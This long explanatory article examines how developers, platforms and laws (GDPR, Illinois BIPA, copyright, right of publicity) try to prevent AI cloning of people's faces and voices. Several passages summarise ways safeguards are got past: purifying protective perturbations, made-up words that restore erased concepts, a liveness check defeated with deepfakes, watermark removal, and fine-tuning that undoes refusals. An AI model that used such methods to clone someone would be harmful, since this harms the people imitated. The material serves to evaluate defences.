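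This reply is reasonable, but it depends on the protection working in the apps casual users choose, even after a social network has compressed the photo. Sun and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that. The extra effort is also shrinking. If ordinary image models can purify photos, an amateur may need no more skill to purify a photo than to clone someone from it.

Platforms could do more than individuals by protecting every photo when a user uploads it, which would cover people who have never heard of perturbations. A platform could also add the perturbation after compressing the photo, and replace its stored copies when a better defence became available. Copies that people had already downloaded would still have the old protection.

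Park and colleagues' method may be fast enough for a platform to protect photos as they are uploaded. A network that received 100 million photos a day would need about 1,200 high-end graphics cards running constantly, or more if the photos were larger than the small ones tested. A big company could afford that. But users might complain about visible patterns, and perturbations that confuse face encoders could interfere with features users like, such as finding all the pictures of one relative. The platform would also still have the originals. When Meta let people generate pictures from public Instagram accounts, its own system did the cloning, and protection at upload would not have stopped Meta from giving that system the unprotected files.

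Chen et al. and Sun et al. both warn that weak defences can give people a false sense of security. The teacher would be worse off if she trusted the software enough to post another hundred photos. Protection makes more sense as an addition to other measures, such as restrictions that developers build into their models and her own choices about what to leave online. Making the 180 unprotected photos private would probably help her more than protecting the other 20. It would also make the protection more useful, because a stranger looking for a picture of her would be much more likely to find a protected one.

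## What can developers and platforms do to prevent cloning?

The schoolteacher can't control the software someone might use to clone her, but the companies that build and run it can. They can try to keep people out of a model before releasing it, check what users want to do with it, and look for clones after users post them.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can start by removing people from the training data. Deleting names from captions makes it harder for a model to connect a name with a face, and deleting duplicate pictures makes the model less likely to memorise them. This mostly protects celebrities, since a cloner can still give the model a photo of someone less famous, such as a teacher.

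Developers can protect people they have never heard of by filtering a whole kind of picture out of the training data. A model trained on few pictures of naked bodies will be bad at adding a naked body to the teacher's face. Stability AI tried this in 2022, when it removed adult content from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. But its filter also removed so many other pictures of people that the model got worse at drawing people, and the company relaxed the filter in version 2.1 a few weeks later. Anyone who downloads such a model can also fine-tune it on the missing material.

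### Erasing a person from a finished model

The only certain way to remove someone's data from a trained model is to retrain it without that data, which is far too expensive to do for every request. Cheaper methods, known as unlearning, adjust the existing weights instead. In image models, the usual method is concept erasure, which changes how the model responds to a particular word or name.

*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota and colleagues, 2023) introduced a well-known method. A diffusion model predicts the noise in a picture, and a celebrity's name in the caption changes that prediction. The method measures the change and trains the model to make the opposite one:

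$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}}=\varepsilon_0(x_t,t)-\eta\,\big[\varepsilon_0(x_t,t,c)-\varepsilon_0(x_t,t)\big]$$

Here $\varepsilon_0$ is the original model's estimate of the noise in the picture $x_t$ at noise level $t$, and $c$ is the name. The part in brackets is the difference the name makes to that estimate, and $\eta$ (eta) sets how strongly training pushes the model in the opposite direction. After training, a request for the celebrity by name should produce a picture of someone else.

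The celebrity's face may still be in the weights, though. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham and colleagues (2023) looked for made-up words that would make a model generate erased subjects again, much as textual inversion finds a word for a new subject. They found such words for every erasure method they tested, without changing the models' weights. Erasure had apparently broken the link between the name and the picture without removing all the information about the subject's appearance.

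Erasing many people at once is also difficult, because each change can damage the model's ability to draw others. *MACE* (Lu and colleagues, 2024) erased up to 100 subjects, including celebrities. A developer could extend the list, but not to everyone. The teacher, for example, may share her name with thousands of people, and the model probably doesn't connect the name with any of their faces, so there is nothing to erase.

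### Models that resist adaptation

Some researchers have tried to make base models that are hard to fine-tune on a particular subject. *IMMA* (Zheng and Yeh, 2023) adjusts a model's weights before release so that later training on that subject is less effective. But the developer has to choose the subject in advance, and a cloner can use an older, unaltered model.

Someone who orders AI portraits of herself and posts them under a pseudonym may not want face-recognition software to link them to her real name. *IDDM* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a model on her photos with her agreement, but makes the resulting pictures harder for that software to match to her.

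It first fine-tunes the model briefly on four of her photos. It then holds the model fixed and slightly alters four other photos so that four face-recognition programs score the model's reconstructions as less similar to her. It continues fine-tuning on the altered photos, and runs this cycle ten times in all. The changes resemble protective perturbations, but the altered photos stay private, so a cloner cannot purify them.

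Dai and colleagues tested this on photos of 50 celebrities, using seven face-recognition programs set to mistake a stranger for the celebrity once in 10,000 comparisons. When they requested "a photo" of the person, the programs matched an average of 94% of the faces from an ordinary DreamBooth model and 62% of those from IDDM. When they requested a "dslr portrait", the figures were 69% and 23%. The protection depends a lot on the wording of the request. An existing tool that alters finished pictures did almost as well as IDDM, with 65% of faces matched for "a photo" and 25% for a "dslr portrait".

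IDDM doesn't prevent unauthorised cloning, because a pupil who wanted a convincing fake of the teacher would have no reason to use it. It could even help a cloner evade the face recognition that platforms use to find clones. The researchers also measured only whether software recognised people, so the teacher's colleagues might still recognise her at once.

### Blocking names and faces

A company that runs a model on its own servers can inspect each request and refuse some. ElevenLabs blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update, a news site about identity technology. Such a list can cover presidents and film stars, but it would not include the teacher.

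A platform that refuses all real faces can protect a person without keeping a list of who to protect. OpenAI's rules for developers using its Sora 2 video model, quoted in the forum thread *Sora 2 API*, banned generating real people and rejected any uploaded image with a human face. Such rules also stop people from making videos of themselves. The thread began with a user asking for a way around the block on reference pictures of people.

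### Reading a sentence aloud

A consent check tries to establish whether a person has agreed to be cloned. A good check for voices displays a new sentence each time, which the user reads into a microphone. Speech-recognition software confirms the words, and other software compares the speaker's embedding with that of the recording to be cloned. A pupil can't pass the check by uploading the teacher's old podcast, because it won't contain the new sentence. Some services use a fixed statement of consent instead, which at least makes the speaker say what she is agreeing to.

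In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested six voice-cloning products and found that four didn't take basic steps to prevent unauthorised cloning, according to its summary, *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*. NBC Miami describes what each one required:

| Product | Consent check in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo | Ticking a box to say the speaker had agreed | No real obstacle |
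| Resemble AI | Recording the voice live | Accepted an existing recording |
| Descript | Recording a specific consent statement | Somewhat effective |

NBC counts five products with weak safeguards, because it includes Resemble AI. Even Descript's check could fail if someone first cloned the voice with another service, so a careful company is still exposed to its competitors' carelessness. Live speech is also weaker proof of identity than it used to be, because software can now change a voice during a conversation (letter from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

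Some companies had stronger checks but didn't use them on every product. Proof News' *AI Tools Make It Easy to Clone Someone’s Voice Without Consent*, an earlier test, quotes ElevenLabs as saying that it required a "voice CAPTCHA" for its $99-a-month professional version. The reporters had used the $5 version. Requiring the check only for the more expensive version makes sense if the company thinks better clones are more dangerous, but a cheap clone can be good enough for a phone call.

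In April 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan asked ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and VEED what they were doing to prevent scams, according to MLex's *US senator writes to AI voice-cloning companies about concerns over scams* (2026). In July, the Consumer Federation of America asked federal and state authorities to investigate Speechify. The company had by then added a script for users to read, but the group's *Draft Complaint* (2026) alleges that the software didn't check whether they had read it. The group says it cloned a private person and a public figure who had given no licence, and made a clone of Joe Biden repeat the message from the New Hampshire robocall.

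These are an advocacy group's allegations, but they show why the details of a consent check matter. Asking someone to read a script looks safer than a tick box, but it adds almost no protection if nobody checks that the recording matches the script. Even a check that works perfectly confirms only that the teacher read a sentence on one day.

### Who had to ask whom in Sora

OpenAI's video app Sora is the best-known attempt to require consent for clones of living people. OpenAI says the first Sora model restricted uploads of faces when it was released in December 2024. The app, released with the Sora 2 model on 30 September 2025, had a more ambitious system called cameos, later renamed characters.

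To make a cameo, users scanned their face and passed a liveness check, which tries to confirm that a real person is in front of the camera. They chose who could put them in videos. OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) promised that users could withdraw this permission at any time and see every video that included them, even other people's drafts. The company also said it took measures to block depictions of public figures who hadn't made a cameo.

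Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, got past the liveness check within 24 hours. Ostrovsky (2025), in *OpenAI’s Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes*, reports that the company's researchers used public footage of chief executives and entertainers, and succeeded with everyone they tried to impersonate. OpenAI replied that the researchers had built a "sophisticated deepfake system". Reality Defender's chief executive said "any smart 10th grader" could do it. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the result is still bad for a check meant to prove identity.

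Users also generated the likeness of the actor Bryan Cranston, who hadn't opted in. OpenAI's policy had required his permission from the start, but its software failed to enforce this. After Cranston complained to the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI apologised and agreed to strengthen its controls, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*. NPR (2025) reports that OpenAI's renewed commitment covered "all artists, performers, and individuals", so the teacher formally had the same right as Cranston.

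Dead people had no such right. After the complaints about videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI let representatives and estates ask it to stop using a historical figure's likeness, but it kept such figures available by default, citing "strong free speech interests", according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025). *Forgiveness Before Permission*, in the University of Miami Law Review, objects that this leaves families to search the internet for abuse. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* describes a similar arrangement for fictional characters at launch.

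| Who appears in the video | Rule | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|
| A living person | Only with a cameo | That person, before anyone made a video |
| A historical figure who has died | Allowed unless the estate objected, from October 2025 | The estate |
| A copyrighted character | Allowed unless the owner objected, at launch | The owner |
| A person in an uploaded photo | Allowed if the user said the person had agreed, from March 2026 | The user |

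The original system probably protected the teacher better than it protected Cranston. Users may be able to generate a famous actor from his name alone, but a pupil would have had to bypass the cameo check or the photo restrictions to supply the teacher's face.

On 23 March 2026, OpenAI began letting Sora users make videos from photos of family and friends if they declared that everyone shown had consented (*Creating with Sora safely*, 2026). OpenAI limited the content of these videos more strictly than that of cameos, and more strictly still if the photo included children. But a pupil could now declare that the teacher had consented without her scanning her face or even knowing about it. For uploaded photos, Sora had replaced its consent check with something much closer to the tick boxes that Consumer Reports criticised.

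OpenAI announced the next day that it would close Sora, so the new rule didn't last long enough for anyone to learn much from it. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that downloads had fallen 45% by January and that a planned $1 billion investment from Disney would not go ahead. Sam Gregory of Witness, a nonprofit that campaigns against deceptive AI, complained that things seemed to change only for business reasons, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI scheduled developers' access to end on 24 September, according to *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

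OpenAI says it will delete the app's data after any final period for exporting videos. It can't delete the copies people have downloaded, so withdrawing a cameo never gave someone complete control over their likeness. OpenAI also didn't make opt-in its general rule. In the resemblance tests described earlier, its GPT-Image-2 model made new pictures of people from uploaded photos, apparently without anything like a cameo check.

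### Searching for a face on YouTube

Platforms can also look for clones after someone uploads them. YouTube's likeness detection works "similarly to Content ID", its system for finding copies of copyrighted material, according to YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*. Content ID searches for parts of a known recording. Likeness detection is harder because a clone may show the teacher in a scene that was never filmed, so the system has to search for her face.

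YouTube extended the tool to members of its Partner Program in September 2025, some politicians and journalists in March 2026, and entertainers in April. In May it opened the tool to all creators aged 18 or over. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* (2026) notes that celebrities can use it without a channel, but the teacher would apparently have to open one. PPC Land reported that the tool covered only faces, with audio planned for later in 2026, so it would miss a clone of her voice played over pictures of a school corridor. People could still complain about a cloned voice through YouTube's privacy process, but they had to find the video first.

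YouTube doesn't automatically remove a video when the tool finds a match. It considers whether the video is realistic, whether it carries an AI label and whether viewers can identify the person, and makes exceptions for parody and satire, according to Digital Watch's *YouTube expands AI likeness detection tool to more creators*. Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) reports that creators have asked YouTube to remove relatively few of the videos they found. Perhaps most matches are harmless, but the figure doesn't cover clones the tool missed or people who never enrolled.

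Matching also becomes harder as more people join. Suppose a million people enrol, and the software compares each face in a new video with all of them. At the cut-off in Dai and colleagues' tests, the expected number of false matches for one stranger's face would be

$$1{,}000{,}000\times\frac{1}{10{,}000}=100.$$

A platform would need a much stricter cut-off, which would miss more genuine clones. Many clones resemble the person imperfectly, which makes this worse. A video could look enough like the teacher to upset her but score too low for the software to report it.

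She would also have to provide a government ID and a video selfie to enrol. Without this check, a stranger could claim her face and ask YouTube to remove her real videos. But YouTube would then hold more biometric data about her, and she can't replace her face if someone steals that data. To search for her, the software also has to analyse the faces of people who never agreed to take part, to rule them out. A voice search would raise the same problem with voiceprints.

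Checking the identity of people who make clones involves a similar trade-off. Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher quoted by Ostrovsky, suggests that platforms verify their users so that the authorities can trace abuse, but he acknowledges that this reduces anonymity. Someone who makes political satire under a false name, for example, might have good reasons to refuse verification.

Platforms can find repeat uploads of a fake without scanning the victim's face, so they need less personal data. They compute a digital fingerprint of a fake they have removed and compare new uploads with it. StopNCII, a service for victims of intimate-image abuse, lets people make the fingerprint on their own device and share it with participating companies without sending the picture. Fingerprinting finds copies of a known fake but not new fakes of the same person. Some laws now set deadlines for platforms to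 remove sexual fakes.

### What watermarks and provenance records can prove

Companies can watermark the output of their models. Sora's videos had a visible watermark at launch, and 404 Media soon found websites that would remove it. An invisible watermark is a pattern hidden throughout the picture or sound that software can read later. If the pattern carries a 40-digit code of ones and zeros, an unmarked file has roughly a one-in-a-trillion chance ($1/2^{40}$) of matching it. Detectors usually accept a few wrong digits so that they can still recognise the mark after compression, but this tolerance makes accidental matches more likely.

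A provenance record is a signed note about where a file came from. Under C2PA, the main industry standard, software computes a fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can then check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. Some Canon and Sony cameras can sign the photos they take in the same way. The record is usually stored with the file as extra data, so a screenshot doesn't include it. The Verge reports that viewers who want to check a record mostly have to upload the file to a website or install a browser extension.

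A valid mark on the recording of Eric Eiswert, the headteacher accused of racism, could have shown within minutes that an AI company's software made it. Its absence wouldn't have shown that the recording was real, because the software might not have added a mark or somebody might have removed it.

A mark on AI-generated media doesn't show that the person imitated agreed to it. If a teacher makes a video of herself and a pupil uses the same AI model to make a fake of her, both videos can carry identical watermarks. A company could add a consent statement to a video's signed record, but its signature would only prove that the company had made the statement. Someone would still have to check the teacher's identity and what she had agreed to.

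### When users run the model themselves

Most of these controls depend on a company running the model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it on their own computer, where no company sees the requests or requires a consent check. They can leave out the software that adds a watermark. They can also often use further fine-tuning to undo a developer's efforts to make the model refuse some requests or to erase certain people from the model.

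The scale of fine-tuning makes it hard to police. Dai and colleagues cite a report that users of one cloud-computing service trained more than 868,000 LoRA models in a single month. Many of these models probably had nothing to do with real people, but nobody could inspect them all by hand. Model-sharing websites can refuse to host clones of real people, but users can still make clones and keep them.

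This seriously limits what safeguards can do, but it doesn't excuse companies from having them. According to Claburn, the Consumer Reports study acknowledges that open-source voice cloning complicates matters but still calls for commercial services to do better. Most people who want to clone someone will look for an easy app first. For example, the users who asked Grok to undress women didn't have to download a model or learn how to run one.

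## Can people stop their data from being used for training?

European law gives the schoolteacher some control over whether her data is used for training, even if the finished model never imitates her. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person, including information that is already public. A developer therefore needs a legal ground to copy her holiday photos or her blog.

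Regulators have punished companies that ignored this. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition database from billions of online photos, €30.5 million. Clearview, which has no office in the EU, called the decision unenforceable.

The GDPR also exempts people who use data for purely personal or household purposes, so it probably doesn't cover a former pupil who makes a chatbot from the teacher's blog and shows it to nobody.

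### The test for legitimate interests

Developers could ask people for consent, but most rely on a ground called "legitimate interests", which doesn't require anyone's agreement. A developer that uses it has to pass a three-part test:

1. It must have a genuine and lawful interest in using the data. A commercial interest can qualify.
2. It must need the data, meaning that no less intrusive method would work about as well.
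3. Its interest must not be outweighed by the interests and rights of the people in the data.

The necessity test is hard to apply to training. A speech model needs a great many recordings, but it doesn't need any particular one, such as the teacher's podcast interview, because another would do just as well. A court will therefore accept necessity much more easily if it looks at the dataset as a whole than if it looks at her interview alone.

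The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, accepted in its Opinion 28/2024 that legitimate interests can justify training, but said much depends on what people could reasonably expect. Regulators should consider where the data came from, what privacy settings the person chose, and whether the person knows the data is online. The teacher therefore has a stronger case over a blog she has half forgotten than over an account she updates every week. A developer can improve its position by, for example, removing names or letting people opt out without giving a reason.

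The GDPR also gives people a right to object when a company relies on legitimate interests. They must base the objection on their own situation, and the company must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue. A teacher with a stalker would have a strong case, but she can only object if she knows who has her data. Developers that scrape the web don't have to contact each person if this would take disproportionate effort, so the only notice may be a general one on a website she has never visited.

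### Meta's training plan in the Cologne court

In spring 2025 Meta announced that from 27 May it would train AI on the public posts of its adult users in the EU. Users who didn't want this could fill in an objection form or make their posts private. A German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop the plan, but the court refused on 23 May.

The judges found that Meta had a legitimate interest and no equally effective alternative. When they weighed this against users' interests, they counted in Meta's favour that the posts were already public and that Meta had told users in advance how to object. Meta had also promised to remove details such as full names and phone numbers.

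Public posts also reveal people's health, religion and politics, and companies normally can't use such information without explicit consent. The court borrowed an approach from European rulings on search engines and held that if a post reveals sensitive information about a third person, the ban takes effect only when that person asks Meta to remove the information.

The court made this decision on an urgent application, without a full trial, and courts elsewhere in the EU can disagree. The privacy group noyb argues that Meta should have asked users to opt in. The objection form also did not fully protect people who used it, because Meta said it might still use information about them if it appeared in someone else's public post. The teacher could have objected on the first day and still ended up in the training data through school trip photos that a parent posted publicly.

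### When a photo or recording becomes biometric data

Under the GDPR, an ordinary photo of a person is personal data but not biometric data. It becomes biometric data when software measures the face in a way that can uniquely identify the person or confirm who they are. The same applies to voice recordings. The strictest rules, which usually require explicit consent, cover biometric data only when a company processes it "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" a person.

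That wording fits Clearview, whose customers want to know who is in a photo, better than it fits cloning. A face encoder computes an embedding that could identify the teacher, but a pupil who uses one already knows who she is and wants new pictures of her. A developer can likewise argue that it computes voice embeddings to teach a model how speech varies, not to find out whose voice it is. If regulators accept that argument, they would apply the same balancing test to training on faces and voices as to training on blog posts.

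### What erasure can mean after training

People can also ask a company to erase their data, for example after a successful objection. Deleting a photo from a dataset is easy, but the right to erasure extends to the model only if the model itself contains personal data. Regulators have disagreed about whether models do. In 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models don't store any personal data.

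The Board rejected this as a general rule. In its view, a model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could use it to identify the people in its training data or extract their data by querying it. For example, it says a generative model fine-tuned on someone's recordings to mimic their voice can't be anonymous. If a company made such a model of the teacher, she could therefore demand that the company erase the whole model. Her claim against a base model would be much weaker, because the developer could probably show that nothing from one interview among hundreds of thousands of hours could be recovered from the model.

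According to the Board, regulators can order a developer to delete unlawfully used data or, if that isn't possible, the entire dataset or model, as long as this is proportionate. On a smaller scale, the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete face-recognition software in 2021 because it had been developed with users' pictures. A regulator is very unlikely to order a developer to delete a model with a billion users over one teacher's blog. The teacher is more likely to get a promise that the developer will leave her data out of the next model and block some outputs about her, since retraining is expensive and unlearning is unreliable.

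In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would keep the balancing test and confirm that AI development can be a legitimate interest, which mostly repeats the Board's view. It would also let developers keep some sensitive data that had accidentally ended up in a training set if removing it took disproportionate effort. In return, people would get an unconditional right to object, so the teacher would no longer have to explain her situation. None of this applies unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

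### Illinois and its price per person

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, but Illinois has had an unusually strict biometrics law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), since 2008. It covers biometric data including fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of face geometry. Before collecting any of these, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. The company must also publish a schedule for destroying the data, and can't sell or profit from it.

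Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) excludes writing samples and photographs, so it doesn't cover the teacher's blog or a photo of her. Courts have, however, allowed claims over face scans that companies made from photos. The law still wouldn't help her much unless she had some connection to Illinois.

Companies take BIPA seriously because people can sue without proving financial loss. The law sets damages of $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In a case about Amazon's Alexa, Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* (2025) reports that about 1.18 million users had voiceprints. If Amazon lost, damages would total about $1.18 billion at the lower rate and $5.9 billion at the higher one.

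The sums used to be even larger. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that every scan was a separate violation, and the burger chain White Castle estimated it could owe its employees more than $17 billion. Illinois changed the law in 2024 to limit damages to one award per person. A federal appeals court has since applied this change to older cases, and Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that experts expect smaller settlements as a result.

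### The voice-training suits

In May 2026 seven Illinois broadcasters, podcasters and audiobook narrators filed nine related lawsuits. Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI* lists the defendants as Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, ElevenLabs, Adobe and Samsung. Musicians had already brought similar claims against Google and the makers of the music generators Suno and Udio.

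Loevy & Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026) alleges that Meta took the plaintiffs' voiceprints from published recordings, without telling or asking them, to build speech models. One of these models can allegedly imitate a voice from a two-second clip. The plaintiffs say their voiceprints are now "encoded in the parameters" of the models, and they want Meta to destroy the models or retrain them without the data. They also claim damages separately under five parts of the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which would come to $5,000 to $25,000 per person, or $500 million to $2.5 billion for a class of 100,000 people.

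They also point out that Meta paid celebrities such as Judi Dench and John Cena for their voices, and that it withheld an AI voice-translation feature from only Illinois and Texas, which both have biometric laws. This is decent evidence that Meta knew about the legal risk, but not that it trained on these seven people.

The companies base their first defence on that gap. Apple's lawyers said of the plaintiffs, "They allege only that their recordings are available on the internet", according to The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026). Google and Meta made the same point in late July, when they asked judges to dismiss their cases. The plaintiffs concede that they are inferring that their recordings were used, because the companies haven't disclosed their training audio. PYMNTS reports that, in Google's case, they argue that long, studio-quality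 recordings of one speaker match what Google's documents call "optimal" training audio.

The objection has some merit, but it is hard for the plaintiffs to answer because only the companies know what they trained on, and tests for detecting a particular recording in a finished model are unreliable. If judges demand proof at the start, a company can protect itself by not disclosing its data, but if they demand very little, anyone who has published a podcast can sue every developer of speech models.

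In its motion to dismiss the musicians' case, Google (2026) also argues that it extracted no voiceprints, that the data couldn't identify the musicians, and that they had licensed their music to YouTube. The licence argument works only against people who uploaded their own recordings. If a podcast host put the teacher's interview on YouTube, only the host accepted YouTube's terms.

None of these suits has established that training on public recordings breaks the law. In late October 2026, Yelovets described the allegations as unproven in *When a voice becomes data*. The nine suits were before seven judges in August, so the first rulings may well conflict. Apple was asking at the time for a single judge to hear them all.

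### Is a feature computed in training a voiceprint?

BIPA doesn't define "voiceprint", but earlier cases suggest that what counts as one depends on whether the data could identify someone. *When Does Public Audio Training Become Voiceprint Collection?*, an analysis by the compliance company Kaamel, compares two of the voice cases below. The other two cases concern pictures, but Google cites both in its defence.

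| Case | What the software did | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter v. McDonald's (2022) | Measured drive-through customers' voices, allegedly to recognise people who came back | The claim could proceed |
| Martell v. X (2024) | Computed a fingerprint of a whole picture to find known illegal images | Dismissed, because the plaintiff hadn't shown that it scanned faces |
| Zellmer v. Meta (2024) | Turned the faces of people without Facebook accounts into numbers | Not covered, because the numbers couldn't identify them |
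| Delgado v. Meta (2026) | Processed voice recordings that people sent through Facebook and Messenger | The claim could go to trial |

*Delgado* is the most important of these cases for training. Judge Susan Illston decided it in May 2026, and the ruling became public in June. Meta argued that it had kept only "mere voice recordings" and had never used them to identify the plaintiff, Natalie Delgado. Illston replied that "BIPA applies if it could" identify her, even if Meta had never done so (quoted in Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*). There was evidence that Meta could link recordings to accounts, so a jury might find for Delgado. In July Illston refused to let Meta appeal immediately.

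The same embedding might therefore fall under the strict rules in Illinois but not in Europe, because Illston's test depends on what the data can be used for and the GDPR's depends on what the company intends to use it for.

But the ruling is harder to apply to public recordings. Delgado had an account, so Meta could attach a name to her voice, while a podcast guest's voice in a scraped dataset may be unlabelled. Illston also declined to say exactly when a recording becomes a voiceprint, and judges in Chicago don't have to follow a ruling from California.

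The outcome may depend heavily on which part of the process the plaintiffs challenge. Many developers prepare audio with software that tells speakers apart, usually by comparing speaker embeddings. The best of these embeddings can identify people very accurately, so they closely resemble voiceprints, even if the developer later deletes them. The compressed tokens that models like VALL-E learn from are more like an ordinary recording in another format. The trained model's weights differ from both because they contain no separate entry for each speaker.

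So the plaintiffs' best argument is probably about data preparation, while their demand that Meta destroy its models depends on the weaker claim about weights. They could strengthen that claim by showing that a model produces a recognisable imitation of one of them without a reference clip. Google says they haven't alleged anything like that.

A service that clones a voice from an uploaded clip is easier to sue. The plaintiffs in Loevy & Loevy's *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026) argue that for ElevenLabs the voiceprint "is the product". A new suit makes a related claim about faces, accusing Grok of collecting biometric data from users who upload photos of themselves for editing, according to Law360's *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans*. If that suit succeeds, the next question will be what a service owes to a person whose photo somebody else uploaded.

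### Why copyright is a poor fit

Copyright doesn't cover a person's face or voice, because neither is a work. The copyright in a photo usually belongs to whoever took it, so the teacher owns the copyright in her selfies but not in the pictures that parents took on school trips. The podcast host probably owns the recording of her interview. The parents or the host could license their material for training without asking her.

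American copyright law also allows people to imitate a recording, because it protects the recorded sounds and not new sounds that resemble them. This defeated part of the case that the voice actors Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage brought against Lovo. The law firm Fredrikson explains that the court refused to treat a clone that merely mimics a voice as a copy of the recording. The judge also dismissed their copyright claim over the use of their voices in training, according to Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025).

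The teacher does own the copyright in her blog. In the United States, though, she would have to register it before suing. The developer would argue that training is fair use, an exception that allows certain socially useful copying. Two federal judges in California accepted that argument in June 2025, in cases about books that Anthropic and Meta had used to train language models. One of the judges added that such training would often be illegal, because machine-written books could flood the market for the originals.

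In September 2026 an appeals court rejected a fair-use defence by ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a competitor's case summaries. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) notes that the court distinguished this tool from generative AI, so whether training generative AI is fair use is still undecided. Someone with a forgotten blog also has a weaker case than a novelist, because the blog has hardly any market to damage.

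Matthew Kugler, a law professor quoted in ABA Journal's *Musicians in this state are suing AI companies under biometric privacy law*, thinks that plaintiffs could get around fair use by suing under BIPA, a biometric privacy law. Google argues that federal copyright law overrides most of the musicians' state claims, including the BIPA claim. If judges agree, copyright law would block a state law that gives people rights in their voices, while giving them no such rights itself. The musicians can reply that measuring a voice is different from copying a song. That seems right if the company did compute something that identifies the singer, so this dispute also depends on what counts as a voiceprint.

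### Is it practical to ask everyone?

Developers argue that they can't ask everybody in a training set for permission. If a dataset contains a million speakers, and finding and asking each one takes ten minutes, the job takes about 167,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work. Meta could hire enough people to finish in a year, so cost alone is a weak excuse for a company of that size, though a much better one for a university laboratory.

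Anonymity is a bigger obstacle to getting consent than cost. To ask an unnamed podcast guest for permission, a developer first has to find out who the guest is, perhaps by matching the voice against other recordings. A consent rule could therefore push companies to identify people in ways that privacy law is supposed to prevent. Developers who say they would rather not know whose voices they have are making a reasonable point.

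They also point to public benefits, such as speech tools for languages that big companies have neglected. Meta trained one of its models on recordings in more than 1,100 languages. Victoria Nassif, one of the narrators suing Meta, sees that model as a competitor because it can generate the kind of Arabic-accented speech that publishers hire her for.

Professional narrators are named on their audiobooks, have agents, and already sell recordings of their voices for a living, so a company could ask their permission. Public benefit doesn't explain why it couldn't. For everyone else, a workable rule might be to tell people before training begins and honour objections without asking for reasons, as the Commission's proposal would require. Developers could also rely more on volunteers and licensed recordings, although recordings of volunteers reading old novels aloud won't teach a model much about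 conversation.

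## Can a person sue over a clone under existing law?

The schoolteacher may find it easier to sue someone who uses a clone of her than to sue a developer that trained on her data. In much of the United States she could rely on the right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their name, image, voice or other marks of identity. Most states recognise some version of it, through a statute, court decisions or both. In general, she would have to show that someone used her identity without permission and for their own advantage. Many states limit this to uses in advertising or selling something.

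One of the oldest versions of the right, which people now associate with celebrities, exists because of an unknown teenager named Abigail Roberson. A flour company printed her portrait on about 25,000 posters without asking her, and in 1902 New York's highest court ruled that no law forbade it. The decision was so unpopular that the state legislature passed a law against it the following year. People still sue under that law, including some who are now suing AI companies.

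### When a company hires an imitator

In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), a federal appeals court held that a company commits a wrong when it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. Ford's advertising agency had wanted Bette Midler for a car commercial. When her agent declined, the agency hired one of her former backing singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could. The agency had a licence for the song but not for Midler's voice. A jury later awarded Midler $400,000.

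Midler won under California's common law, the rules that judges develop case by case. The state's publicity statute didn't help her, because the court read "voice" in it to mean a person's own voice, and the commercial used someone else's. California law hasn't settled whether a voice clone counts as the person's own voice or as an imitation. A clone contains no piece of any recording of the person, but software computes it from one.

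Tom Waits, who refused on principle to appear in advertisements, sued Frito-Lay over a Doritos commercial in which a singer closely imitated him. He won about $2.5 million, most of which the same appeals court upheld in 1992. *Waits v. Frito-Lay* clarified that a singer's voice is widely known if many people over a fairly large area know it, even if the singer isn't a superstar. The trial judge also told the jurors that the commercial had to make listeners who knew Waits's voice believe he was singing, not just remind them of him.

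### Does the person have to be famous?

The teacher's voice is not widely known, so she couldn't use *Midler*. People who aren't famous generally struggle with such claims. *What's in a Voice?*, a 2022 law review note by Wells-Edwards, explains that they usually have to show that their identity has some commercial value, and cites a 1985 case from Washington, DC.

That requirement is less of an obstacle than it sounds, at least for photos. In 2011 a federal judge in California let ordinary Facebook users sue over adverts that showed their names and pictures to their friends. A friend's apparent recommendation is worth something to an advertiser even if the friend isn't famous. New York's statute has no fame requirement. An unknown person therefore has a decent claim when a company puts her face in an advert, but a much weaker one when a company imitates her voice in a state that follows *Midler*.

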